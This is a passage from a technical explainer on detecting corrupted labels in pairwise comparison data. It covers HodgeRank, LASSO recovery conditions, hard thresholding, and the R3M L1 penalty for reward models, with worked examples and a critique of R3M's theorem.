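For any given γ, ordinary least squares finds the best scores. The matrix H = X(XᵀX)†Xᵀ, where † denotes a pseudoinverse, turns any set of reports into the nearest set that fits a ranking perfectly. P = I − H keeps what is left over. Substituting the best scores into the objective leaves a problem in γ alone: minimise

½ ‖P(Y − γ)‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of γ).

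Because PX = 0, P removes every consistent ranking, whatever its scores. The true scores therefore have no effect on the search for outliers.

What remains is inconsistency around cycles. Picture the items as points and each comparison as an edge between two of them. Around any closed loop, the score differences cancel:

(θ_A − θ_B) + (θ_B − θ_C) + (θ_C − θ_A) = 0.

If the reports around a loop don't sum to zero, the excess must come from noise or outliers. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced this analysis, now known as HodgeRank, which splits the reports into a global ranking, inconsistencies within triangles and inconsistencies around longer loops. The LASSO then searches for a small number of comparisons that could explain both kinds of inconsistency.

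Suppose four items A, B, C and D have true scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the judges compare every pair without noise, except that one report is reversed, so A loses to D by 3 instead of winning by 3. Least squares gives A and D scores of 0, B a score of 0.5 and C a score of −0.5.

| Comparison | Report | Difference in fitted scores | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A – C | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
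| A – D (corrupted) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| B – C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B – D | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C – D | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The bad report lowers A from first place and gives four correct comparisons large residuals. Flagging every least-squares residual above 1 would flag all five comparisons, but the LASSO flags only A – D. Once λ falls below 3, the outlier variable for A – D absorbs most of the error, and the other residuals shrink to λ/2, which stays below the LASSO's threshold however small λ becomes.

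### Three conditions for exact recovery

Xu and colleagues (2014) give three general conditions under which this works. Let S be the set of corrupted comparisons, P_SS the part of P that relates corrupted comparisons to one another, and P_CS the part that relates clean comparisons to corrupted ones.

The **restricted eigenvalue** condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of P_SS to be above zero, which means no combination of errors within S looks like a consistent ranking. Without this condition, the sizes of the outliers would not be unique even if the corrupted comparisons were known.

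**Irrepresentability** requires the absolute values in each row of the matrix P_CS P_SS⁻¹ to sum to less than 1. Each sum measures how closely errors in S can resemble an error in one particular clean comparison. Together with the first condition and a large enough λ, this ensures that the method flags no clean comparison (no swamping).

**Large outliers.** Every outlier must exceed a threshold that depends on λ, and therefore on the noise. With this condition added, the method misses no corrupted comparison.

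When all three conditions hold and λ is suitable, the method recovers the wrong comparisons exactly with probability at least 1 − 2/N. Without the first condition, the answer is not unique. If irrepresentability fails, the method flags at least one clean comparison with probability above one half. If the outliers are too small, the chance of finding them all with the right signs is below one half.

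The required outlier size grows with the square root of log N because a larger dataset contains more extreme noise. It grows more slowly than the log n margin limit for Bradley-Terry labels because Gaussian noise produces fewer extreme values.

### Which comparisons a graph can single out

The first two conditions depend on the graph and on where the corrupted comparisons lie, so small cases can be worked out by hand.

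Suppose A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and C beats A by 2. The reports sum to 4 around the triangle, and P gives each edge a residual of 4/3. An error of 4 in any one of the three comparisons would produce these same residuals. The irrepresentability sum is 1, so the condition fails and sparse recovery cannot single out any edge.

Longer loops have the same problem. Osting, Darbon and Osher show in *Statistical Ranking Using the ℓ1-Norm on Graphs* that least squares spreads the error evenly around a single loop. Minimising the sum of absolute residuals can instead put all the error on one edge, but the sum is the same whichever edge that is.

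*Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (2015), a paper about predicting qualities such as how interesting an image is, gives an example with five images whose true order is A < B < C < D < E. Three people compare each neighbouring pair and also compare A with E. The majority is right on the four neighbouring pairs and wrong on A and E. The paper argues that a global fit would catch this error, which majority voting misses. But the votes are two to one on every pair, and the majorities form a loop (A < B < C < D < E < A), so the comparisons alone give no reason to suspect the A–E majority more than any other. The method would need the image features it also uses to find the error.

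Osting and colleagues also consider two inconsistent triangles that share an edge. An error of 3 on the shared edge explains both inconsistencies, and the errors in any other explanation add up to more. Sparse recovery can therefore identify the shared edge, which has an irrepresentability sum of 1/2. It can't identify an error on any other edge, because the two unshared edges of each triangle lie on exactly the same loops. The same problem affects any item that appears in only two comparisons, even in a large graph. Every loop through the item uses both comparisons, so the learner can't tell which is wrong.

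**A complete graph.** Suppose the judges compare every pair of n items once. The diagonal entries of P are (n − 2)/n. Its entry for two comparisons that share an item is 1/n or −1/n, and its entry for two comparisons with no item in common is zero. With one outlier, the largest irrepresentability sum is therefore

(1/n) / ((n − 2)/n) = 1/(n − 2).

This is 1 for three items (the triangle), 1/2 for four, and 1/14 for 16. It falls because each additional item adds another triangle that contains the corrupted comparison, and these triangles share no other edge.

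Suppose that k of an item's n − 1 comparisons are corrupted by the same amount in its favour. Two explanations fit the data. Either these k comparisons are outliers, or the item really is that much better and the other n − 1 − k comparisons are outliers. The largest irrepresentability sum is the ratio of the two counts, k/(n − 1 − k). Recovery requires this ratio to be below 1, so k must be less than half of the item's comparisons. When k is more than half, the method accepts the corrupted labels (masking) and flags the correct ones (swamping).

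Later theorems have similar limits. *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* (2019) reviews guarantees that hold even when the corrupted comparisons form an arbitrary set, provided that no item has too many of them relative to the number of items. The total number of errors therefore matters less than how concentrated they are. For a reward model, errors from a shared bias towards one kind of response are more dangerous than the same number of random errors.

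No value of λ will flag a comparison whose edge lies on no cycle. For example, if an item appears in only one comparison, its score can move to fit whatever the label is, so the residual is zero and the first condition fails. Osting and colleagues note that the results of a single-elimination tournament always fit some ranking perfectly. This would be true even if every result had been recorded wrongly.

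### When each response appears only once

Reward-model data usually look like the last case. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, which also uses the Bradley-Terry model. Chatbot Arena had ranked 130 language models from over 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model. In reward modeling, each response typically appears in only one comparison. Estimating a separate score for each of n items requires at least on the order of n log n comparisons. For 20,000 responses, that is roughly 200,000 comparisons, up to a constant factor, but pairing each response once gives only 10,000.

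The number of independent cycles in a graph is

comparisons − items + separate pieces.

With N comparisons and 2N responses that each appear once, the graph has N separate pieces, so the formula gives N − 2N + N = 0 cycles. Without cycles, P is zero, so any set of labels fits perfectly and the LASSO flags nothing, even if every label is wrong.

Some datasets have more than two responses per prompt. UltraFeedback, a public dataset that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses, has four. If annotators compared all six pairs, the learner could locate a single large error, as in the example of A, B, C and D. But if two equal errors favoured the same response, two of its three comparisons would be corrupted, and the method would flag the correct one. Sun and colleagues argue for asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, mainly because it may produce better reward models. This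 could also create loops that span prompts, which comparisons within a prompt cannot do.

Otherwise, comparisons can be connected only through features that the reward model shares across prompts. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, such as accuracy, politeness and length. The learner then estimates d weights instead of 2N separate scores. *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* shows that using features changes the number of dimensions in which outliers can be visible from N − n + 1, for a connected graph, to N − d. If 10,000 comparisons depend on 100 features, 9,900 dimensions remain.

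The same conditions apply, with feature differences in place of the rows of X. If one feature decides every comparison and always differs by the same amount, a single outlier has an irrepresentability sum of 1/(N − 1). All the other comparisons help to check it, even though no response appears twice.

The image study supports this account. Its method predicted image interestingness better than a version that looks for outliers without using features. The study used 1,000 training images and reduced their 932 features to 150 for the detection step, because outliers are easier to detect with fewer features. The advantage was smaller for videos, where thousands of comparisons covered only 20 training videos at a time and the graph already had many cycles.

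Even when comparisons share features, a wrong label can go undetected if its comparison involves a rare feature. The diagonal entries of H, called leverages, measure how much a comparison's fitted value changes when its own report changes by one unit. They add up to d, so the average is d/N. But suppose only one comparison in the dataset involves a certain kind of security hole, and the model has a feature for it. That comparison has a leverage of 1, because the feature's weight can adjust to fit its label perfectly. It behaves like an edge on no cycle, so the method can't flag it even if its label is wrong.

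If the model has no feature for the security hole, a correct label can look like an outlier. In the image study, people similarly found a picture of a woman on a bench more interesting than one of an attractive beach, and the method treated their judgment as an error. The paper suggests that her odd facial expression or the camera she was holding made the picture interesting, and that the features were too crude to capture such details. Another failure in the study involved two cartoon videos so similar that people could have chosen either one.

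*Deep Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction in Crowdsourcing* (2019) extends the approach to deep networks and reports better outlier detection. But the N − d count does not guarantee that a large neural reward model can detect outliers. Such a model often has far more parameters than there are comparisons, so it can fit even corrupted labels if trained long enough. Whether it can detect outliers then depends on what it learns first and when training stops, which the three conditions do not cover.

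### How many outliers hard thresholding can handle

A faster method replaces the LASSO penalty with a fixed number of outliers, K. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE*, call it iterative hard thresholding. It repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the current outlier estimates from the reports and fit the scores by least squares.
2. Compute the residuals of the original reports, keep the K largest as the new outlier estimates and set the rest to zero.

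With K = 3, for example, the residuals (−1, 5, 2, −4, −6) become (0, 5, 0, −4, −6).

The guarantee requires K to be at least the true number of outliers and a quantity h to be below 1/2. h is the largest eigenvalue among all blocks of H that cover at most 3K comparisons. (The paper calls it θ, which here denotes the scores.) h measures how well a ranking could fit errors in 3K comparisons. Without noise, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most 2h, so the error shrinks to zero when h is below 1/2.

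The paper gives the example of ten items, one comparison per pair and K = 1, for which h = 0.4. This can be checked by hand. In a complete graph, each block of H is 1/n times a matrix with the same largest eigenvalue as the Laplacian of the chosen edges. For three edges, that eigenvalue is 3 if they form a triangle, about 3.41 if they form a chain, and 4 if they all meet at one item, which is the largest possible value for three edges. So h = 4/10 = 0.4.

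In general, the worst case is 3K edges that meet at one item, with an eigenvalue of 3K + 1. As long as an item has that many comparisons,

h = (3K + 1)/n.

| Items | Comparisons | Most outliers covered | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1 | 2.2% |
| 16 | 120 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16 | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 | 0.03% |

At n = 100, h is 0.49 for K = 16 and 0.52 for K = 17, so the guarantee covers at most 16 outliers among 4,950 comparisons. This share shrinks as n grows because the guarantee must hold even if all the errors involve the same item.

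Noise makes the requirement much stricter. To find every outlier, h must be below 1/2 minus the ratio of the noise vector's length to the smallest outlier's size. With 45 comparisons, that length is about √45 ≈ 6.7 times the standard deviation of one noise term. In the ten-item example, the outlier would have to be about 67 times that standard deviation.

These conditions are sufficient, and the method can work well even when they don't hold. In simulations, Xu and colleagues (2017) found that hard thresholding detected outliers about as well as the LASSO and was up to 90 times faster.

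### A simulation without close calls

Xu and colleagues (2014) tested how well sparse recovery works when corruption is common. They put 16 items in a random order and generated 1,000 comparisons between random pairs, with each label naming the higher item. They then reversed a random share of the labels and ranked all the comparisons by how early the LASSO flagged them as λ fell.

They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. The table shows averages over 20 runs.

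| Flip rate | AUC, 1,000 comparisons | AUC, 5,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 30% | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| 45% | 0.782 | 0.933 |
| 50% | 0.503 | 0.501 |

At a flip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information about the order, and detection is no better than chance. At lower rates, more comparisons improve detection a great deal. The method also performed well with more outliers than the hard-thresholding guarantee covers. If the judges compared each of the 120 pairs exactly eight times, that guarantee would cover 18 outliers in 960 comparisons, or 1.9%. At a 5% flip rate there were 50 outliers in 1,000 comparisons, but they were scattered at random rather than concentrated on one item.

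An AUC of 0.999 still falls short of exact recovery. With 50 flipped and 950 clean comparisons, there are 47,500 pairs of one flipped and one clean comparison, and about 48 of these pairs would be ranked in the wrong order.

Two features of the simulation make detection much easier than in real preference data. The first is that judges compare each pair about eight times (1,000 comparisons over 120 pairs), so most flips can be detected from the other votes on the same pair. If each of nine votes has a 30% chance of being flipped, the majority is right 90% of the time. Most reward-model comparisons have only one label, and their responses appear in no other comparison.

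The second is that the clean labels follow the true order exactly. The eighth-best item always beats the ninth-best unless the label is flipped, so clean labels are never wrong, even for items close in rank. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, drew the clean labels in their simulation from the Bradley-Terry model.

Even a learner that already knows the true order cannot perfectly separate flipped labels from clean ones. Suppose all comparisons have true margin d and some labels are flipped at random. A flipped label contradicts the true order with probability σ(d), and a clean one with probability σ(−d). The learner can only rank labels that contradict this order as more suspicious than the rest, so if it breaks ties at random, its AUC is exactly σ(d). This is 0.55 at a margin of 0.2, 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.98 at 4. The AUC does not depend on the flip rate, and more comparisons cannot raise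 it.

### Cycles without corruption

Sparse recovery treats inconsistency as a sign of error, but correct labels can be inconsistent too. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator labels sincerely and consistently.

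*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences only if they contain no such cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability that a cycle exists approaches one as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) simulates several types of annotator and finds that pooling their labels can produce data that no Bradley-Terry model fits.

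Differences in criteria have the same effect. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds cycles from UltraFeedback by choosing three responses, each of which beats another on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Each comparison is correct by its own criterion, but a sparse method that made the three labels consistent would have to treat at least one of them as corrupted.

Sometimes, though, the inconsistency does point to a judgment that most people got wrong. Xu and colleagues (2014) analysed online comparisons of distorted images, including one with a blurred foreground and another with blocky patches in the background. Seven people preferred the blocky image and four the blurred one. After the researchers removed the 5% of votes that looked most like outliers, the fitted ranking put the blurred image ahead because of how the two had fared against other images. They then asked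 20 more people to judge the pair carefully in a laboratory, and 80% preferred the blurred image. They think some of the online judges looked only at the foreground. The comparison was hard because the deciding flaw, in the background, was easy to miss. This is only one pair, so it doesn't show how often other comparisons correct a mistaken majority.

### Why close calls break the large-outlier condition

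The theory assumes that outliers are much larger than ordinary noise. This is reasonable when judges report how strongly they prefer one option, since a report of −30 stands out among others near 2. It is much less reasonable when judges only name a winner, because every report is then +1 or −1.

For a pair with true margin d, the average clean label is σ(d) − σ(−d) = tanh(d/2). If the difference in fitted scores equals this average, the residual depends only on whether the label agrees with the true order.

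| True margin | Difference in fitted scores | Size of residual, label agrees | Size of residual, label contradicts | Clean labels that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.8% |

An honest error and a flip that contradicts the order leave the same residual, so no choice of λ can flag one without the other.

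With 1,000 comparisons on a dense graph, the theorem requires outliers larger than 5 standard deviations of the noise. On a close call, a clean label is nearly a coin toss between +1 and −1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1. Flipping the label changes it by only 2, which is too small to meet the requirement.

For labels of this kind, Xu and colleagues (2014) suggest setting λ = 1. If the fitted scores put A above B by any amount, even 0.01, a label in favour of B has a residual larger than 1, and the method flags it. On the two nearly identical thank-you notes, with their margin of 0.2, this rule would flag 45% of the clean labels. It also flags labels that agree with the fitted order when the gap exceeds 2, but the gaps are often smaller than that.

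The effect is visible in real data. Xu and colleagues (2017) analysed 3,840 votes comparing the quality of 16 versions of a video, 32 for each pair. Their adaptive method estimated that 716 votes, or 18.6%, were outliers. But if every pair had a true margin of 1.5 and no vote were corrupted, about 18% of votes would still go to the worse version.

The votes on one pair of videos split 17 to 15. The LASSO and hard thresholding flagged the 17 votes for one video because the fitted ranking put the other slightly ahead. The adaptive method ranked the two videos the other way round and flagged the other 15 votes. Each method therefore treated about half of the votes on a near-tie as outliers.

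This partly follows from how the paper defines an outlier. For binary labels, its adaptive method counts any vote against the true order as an outlier, including honest errors. The paper notes that dropping all the minority votes need not change the order of the items. Dropping them is fine if the goal is a ranking, but a reward model needs those votes to learn which comparisons are close.

Sports results make the distinction clearer because there is little doubt about who won. Nikolay Davydenko's win over Rafael Nadal was one of the eight most suspicious results among the 4,074 tennis matches in the 2014 study. All four of the study's ranking methods put Nadal third and Davydenko 37th or lower. The other seven results were also wins by lower-ranked players. All eight were upsets, which should happen occasionally under the Bradley-Terry model, rather than recording errors.

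A higher λ would spare the close calls. Suppose a learner knows the average clean label for every pair and the flip rate e. A contradictory label is more likely than not to be a flip when the true margin exceeds log((1 − e)/e). At that margin the average clean label is 1 − 2e, so a contradictory label has a residual of 2 − 2e. The best cut-off for minimising total errors is therefore

λ = 2(1 − e).

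The suggested λ = 1 is therefore best only when half of all labels are flipped. At a flip rate of 10%, the formula gives λ = 1.8, which corresponds to the margin cut-off of 2.2 for a perfect learner. Like that cut-off, it misses every flip on comparisons with smaller margins.

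## How an L1 penalty flags labels in reward learning

The LASSO detects outliers among numerical reports that a least-squares model should fit. Reward models instead learn from binary labels, using the logistic loss. R3M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, gives each label an outlier variable and an L1 penalty proportional to that variable's absolute value. With the logistic loss, whether R3M flags a comparison depends only on how its fitted margin compares with a single threshold set by the penalty.

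### The model and its penalty

R3M closely resembles an earlier method for ordinary classification. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters* (Tibshirani, 2013) gives every training example its own shift in the log-odds, so that the predicted probability for a mislabeled example can move towards its given label. This is the same as adding one feature per example, which equals 1 for that example and 0 for all others, so standard software can fit the model. In a set of 62 tissue samples, nine of which probably had the wrong label, the method flagged seven of the nine and no other samples.

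R3M puts the fitted margin m in place of the classifier's log-odds. It chooses the rewards and the outlier variables δ that minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

The label that gives 50 °C as the boiling point of water has a fitted margin of −5. With δ at zero, its logistic loss is 5.01. Setting δ to 8 cuts the loss to 0.05 but adds a penalty of 8λ. A smaller shift may give a lower total, and the best shift depends on λ.

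Bukharin and colleagues scale λ in two ways. Their training updates weigh one comparison's loss against one comparison's penalty, as in the formula above, and the λ values in their experiments fit this scale. Their overall objective averages the losses over all n comparisons but sums the penalties, so the equivalent λ is n times smaller. Below, λ is on the first scale except where the theorem requires the second.

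### The flag rule

Suppose the rewards are fixed for the moment. A negative δ never helps, because it makes the reported label less likely and still adds a penalty of λ|δ|. Raising δ above zero lowers the logistic loss at the rate σ(−(m + δ)) and raises the penalty at the rate λ.

If σ(−m) is at most λ, the first small increase already costs at least as much as it saves, so δ stays at zero. Otherwise δ grows until the two rates are equal:

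σ(−(m + δ)) = λ, which means m + δ = log(1/λ − 1).

The best outlier variable is therefore

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}.

R3M flags a comparison when its fitted margin is below log(1/λ − 1). At this threshold the learner gives the reported label a probability of 1 − λ, so R3M flags every label whose probability is below 1 − λ.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Take a comparison and compute its fitted margin from the current reward model.
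2. Set δ by the formula above.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the reward model by one gradient step.

The second step takes almost no time, so R3M takes about as long as ordinary training. δ depends only on the current fitted margin, so ranking comparisons by δ gives the same order as ranking them by how badly the model fits them, except that all unflagged comparisons tie at zero. Any advantage R3M has as a detector must therefore come from training a better reward model.

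The table shows how the rule treats clean labels when the learner is perfect, so only honest errors have negative margins. The last four columns give the share of clean labels flagged at each true margin.

| λ | Threshold for the fitted margin | Flags labels with probability below | Margin 0.2 | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |
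| 0.3 | 0.85 | 70% | 100% | 27% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 45% | 27% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 0.75 | −1.10 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 0.85 | −1.73 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 1.8% |

Below λ = 0.5 the threshold is positive, and R3M flags some labels that match the learned reward. At λ = 0.3 it flags both possible labels on the two thank-you notes, so the flag only shows that the two notes have similar rewards. At λ = 0.1 it also flags both possible labels on pairs with a true margin of 2, where annotators pick the better response 88% of the time.

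Above λ = 0.5, R3M flags only labels that contradict the learned reward, and it skips mild contradictions. If the learned reward is correct, R3M flags at most a fraction 1 − λ of the clean labels on any pair. For λ = 0.85, the worst case is a pair with a true margin just above 1.73, where about 15% of clean labels are honest errors and R3M flags all of them. But it misses every corrupted label on pairs with smaller margins.

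The ten invented comparisons from the first section show the same trade-off for an imperfect learner. With their fitted margins held fixed, the rule flags all three corrupted labels at λ = 0.1, but also four of the seven clean ones, including a clear and correct label with a margin of 2.0. At λ = 0.3, it still flags all three corrupted labels, but only three clean ones. At 0.75 and 0.85, it flags no clean labels and only one corrupted label, the clear error in comparison 3.

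The threshold has a simple relation to the flip rate e. For a learner that knows the true reward, a label is more likely than not to be a flip when its margin is below −log((1 − e)/e). R3M's threshold equals this cut-off when

λ = 1 − e.

So λ = 0.85 would minimise total detection errors if 15% of labels were flipped, and λ = 0.75 would do so if 25% were. By the same formula, λ = 0.3 corresponds to a flip rate of 70% and λ = 0.1 to a flip rate of 90%. At either of those rates, most labels would be wrong, so the assumption that outliers are sparse would fail.

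A low λ may still produce few flags if the model is confident and has few small margins. Tibshirani trained a classifier to recognise people's names in text, using labels from an automatic system that was wrong on about 4% of examples. Tibshirani set λ to 0.01, which puts the threshold at 4.6, so that the share of flagged examples would roughly match the error rate. The model had about 190,000 features for 88,000 examples and could fit most of the examples with very large margins.

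R3M can also flag a hard correct comparison that isn't close. The security expert's correct label has a fitted margin of −2 because the learner scores the longer program higher, and R3M flags it at every λ in the table. Bukharin and colleagues discuss a related case, in which the true reward changes abruptly in some region and a neural network fits it poorly. They see an advantage in R3M's ability to treat data from such a region as outliers, because the model then fits the rest better, but they acknowledge that learning inside the region does not improve. If security holes lie in that region, the developer may not want this tradeoff.

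### A flagged label keeps its influence

One might expect a flagged label to drop out of training. To see what actually happens, substitute the best δ back into the objective. With t = log(1/λ − 1), each comparison then costs

- log(1 + e^(−m)) if m ≥ t
- −log(1 − λ) + λ(t − m) if m < t.

The loss follows the ordinary logistic curve down to the threshold and is a straight line below it. This is the logistic counterpart of the Huber loss that the LASSO produced for numerical reports. *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency* (2012) shows that L1-penalized outlier variables modify a broad class of losses in the same way.

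Call the size of the loss's slope the label's pull, since it measures how strongly the label pushes its own margin upwards in training. In ordinary training the pull is σ(−m). In R3M it is

min{σ(−m), λ}.

Every flagged label therefore has a pull of exactly λ, however badly it contradicts the model. The table compares this with the pull under ordinary training and under a loss built for a known 10% rate of flipped labels.

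| Fitted margin | Ordinary loss | R3M, λ = 0.3 | R3M, λ = 0.85 | Known 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.85, the 50 °C label loses only about a seventh of its influence on the fit. At λ = 0.3 it loses more than two thirds, but so does any other label with a strongly negative margin, and a close call with a margin of zero loses two fifths. An unflagged label never has more influence than a flagged one. By contrast, a learner given the flip rate almost ignores the 50 °C label and still learns from labels that contradict its estimates less strongly.

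The outlier variable has the same bias towards zero. At λ = 0.85, the 50 °C label gets a δ of 3.27, which raises its fitted probability to only 15%, so the remaining error still affects the reward model's fit.

*Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise* (2020) proves that losses of this clipped shape are not robust to label noise. They limit each label's influence, but the loss on a wrong label still grows without bound as its margin falls. The paper fixes this by splitting the loss into two steps. The logistic function turns the margin into a probability, and a base loss, the negative logarithm, turns that probability into the loss value. The paper clips only the slope of the base loss. As a margin becomes very negative, the probability hardly changes with it, so the label's influence fades to zero.

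*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a certain share of the data is corrupted. Its method drops that share of the comparisons, choosing those to which the current reward model assigns the lowest probability, then refits the model and repeats. Like R3M, it picks out the comparisons with the lowest fitted margins. But it always drops the same share, even from clean data, and the dropped labels have no effect on the next fit.

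One of Tibshirani's simulations, which flipped 30% of the negative labels at random in data with 50 features, suggests how much the remaining influence can matter. Ordinary logistic regression classified 79.6% of new examples correctly, and adding the L1 shift parameters raised this to 81.1%. A model that estimated the flip probabilities reached 87.1%, but the simulation favoured that model because it matched the model's assumptions exactly. When Tibshirani generated data that departed slightly from the logistic model, the shift parameters did better, with 94.1% correct against 90.3% for the flip model.

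Tibshirani also found that shift parameters help less when errors are concentrated near the boundary between the classes. Drawing features from a bell-shaped distribution instead of a uniform one put more examples near the boundary and reduced the improvement by up to one percentage point. Logistic regression already tolerates errors there, because a wrong label on a close case contradicts the model's prediction only slightly.

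When λ is below 0.5, a flag (a positive δ) is poor evidence that a label is corrupted. Tibshirani points out a similarity with support vector machines, classifiers that try to keep every example at a minimum distance from the boundary. They give each example a slack variable, which is positive whenever the example falls short of that distance, even if it is on the correct side. R3M's δ works in much the same way at low λ. Training pushes equally hard to raise each comparison's margin until it reaches the threshold, and δ measures the shortfall. This can still be a reasonable way to train a reward model. In later simulations by Luo and colleagues, however, an L1 method of this kind flagged about a third of the clean comparisons.

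### What the theorem proves

Bukharin and colleagues write that R3M can consistently learn the true reward and identify outliers, provided that the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. Their theorem assumes that at most s comparisons have a non-zero δ and that the rewards and outlier variables are bounded. It gives every prompt-response pair its own reward, and there are p of these. With high probability,

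average squared error of the margins + average squared error of the outlier variables ≤ K(4s/n + C₀p/n).

Both averages run over the n comparisons. K depends on how large the rewards and outlier variables can be, and C₀ is a fixed constant.

The theorem doesn't establish exact recovery, because the average error can be small even when the flags are badly wrong. For example, if the learner gives every clean comparison a δ of 0.01, it flags all of them but adds less than 0.0001 to the average squared error.

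The theorem sets λ = 1/n on the second scale, where the objective averages the losses and sums the penalties. This choice causes a more serious problem, which the reader can check with the flag rule.

1. Multiply the whole objective by n. This doesn't change which rewards and outlier variables minimise it, but λ becomes n × 1/n = 1 on the scale of the flag rule.
2. The threshold is log(1/1 − 1) = log 0, or minus infinity. No fitted margin is below it. Put differently, raising δ lowers the logistic loss at a rate that is always less than 1, while the penalty rises at a rate of exactly 1.
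3. Every estimated outlier variable is therefore zero, and R3M flags nothing.

Estimating every outlier variable δ as zero can satisfy the theorem's bound on their error. If no true δ is larger than C in size, this estimate has an average squared error of at most C²s/n, because only s of the true values are non-zero. The theorem's bound is also of order s/n, and its constant is large enough to allow this error, since 4K is always larger than C².

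Suppose √n of n comparisons have corrupted labels, each with a δ of 8. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 are corrupted and the all-zero estimate has an average squared error of 0.64. With a million comparisons, 1,000 are corrupted and the error is 0.064. The error tends to zero as n grows, even though the estimate never flags a corrupted label.

When every δ is zero, the objective is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with bounded rewards, so the part of the theorem about rewards applies to ordinary training. A few corrupted labels do little harm there, because if s is no larger than p, the bound on the reward error has the same order as it would with clean labels.

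Bukharin and colleagues chose λ = 1/n because their proof needs the penalty to be at least as steep as the loss in every outlier variable, and the loss is never steeper than 1/n. A smaller λ could sometimes meet the same requirement. On the scale of the flag rule, the requirement for a clean comparison with fitted margin m is σ(−m) ≤ λ, which is also the condition for not flagging it. The proof therefore covers only values of λ that leave every clean comparison unflagged, including those with honest errors. A λ of 0.85 fails this requirement if even one clean label has a fitted margin below −1.73. Among 10,000 clean comparisons with a true margin of 2, a perfect learner would find about 1,200 such labels.

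The bound is also very loose for large errors. If outlier variables can be as large as 8, K exceeds 35 million. With 10% of labels corrupted, the first term of the bound is then over 14 million, while estimating every δ as zero gives an error of at most 6.4. Luo and colleagues object that the theory requires the share of flipped labels to shrink as the dataset grows, which does not happen in real preference data.

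The second term, C₀p/n, does not shrink if each response appears in only one comparison, because p is then at least 2n. Bukharin and colleagues say their result extends to rewards that are linear in a set of features. The number of features would then replace p, so the term would shrink as n grows, but a flag would still require λ below 1.

### Three robots and three kinds of noise

The experiments use smaller penalties than the theorem, so R3M does flag comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues first tested it on three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper). They generated labels from the simulator's true rewards, added noise in one of three ways, trained a reward model and then trained the robot to maximise the learned reward. They compared R3M with the ordinary logistic loss.

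With **stochastic noise**, the label is correct with probability σ(d/τ), where d is the true margin between the better and worse behaviour and τ is 1, 2 or 3. When the margin is 3, the label is wrong 5% of the time at τ = 1 and 27% of the time at τ = 3.

Under **myopic noise**, the simulated annotator compares two 16-step clips but gives earlier steps less weight. The last two steps have 91% of the total weight with a discount of 0.3 and 51% with a discount of 0.7, so a higher discount means less corruption.

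The **irrational noise** model corrupts some of the labels in each batch. A parameter p, unrelated to the p in the theorem, sets how many. At p = 1/3, the model corrupts 6.25% of the labels, or 4 in a batch of 64.

The stochastic model contains no corrupted labels, so every wrong label in these tests is an honest error. At τ = 1 the model is the Bradley-Terry model, and at τ = 2 or 3 it is the Bradley-Terry model with every true reward divided by τ, which doesn't change which behaviour is best. Bukharin and colleagues call these errors corruption too, and note that they are more likely when the true preference is unclear.

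Averaged over ten training runs, R3M's return (the true reward the robot collected) was higher than the baseline's in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, noise model and noise level. The exception was HalfCheetah with irrational noise at p = 1/3, the lowest level. The two methods' returns on individual runs overlapped somewhat, and R3M's gains were largest at high noise levels.

These results show that R3M often trains better robots, but the chosen values of λ suggest that the improvement often doesn't come from finding corrupted labels.

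| Noise | Level | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | τ = 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Stochastic | τ = 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stochastic | τ = 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Myopic | discount 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
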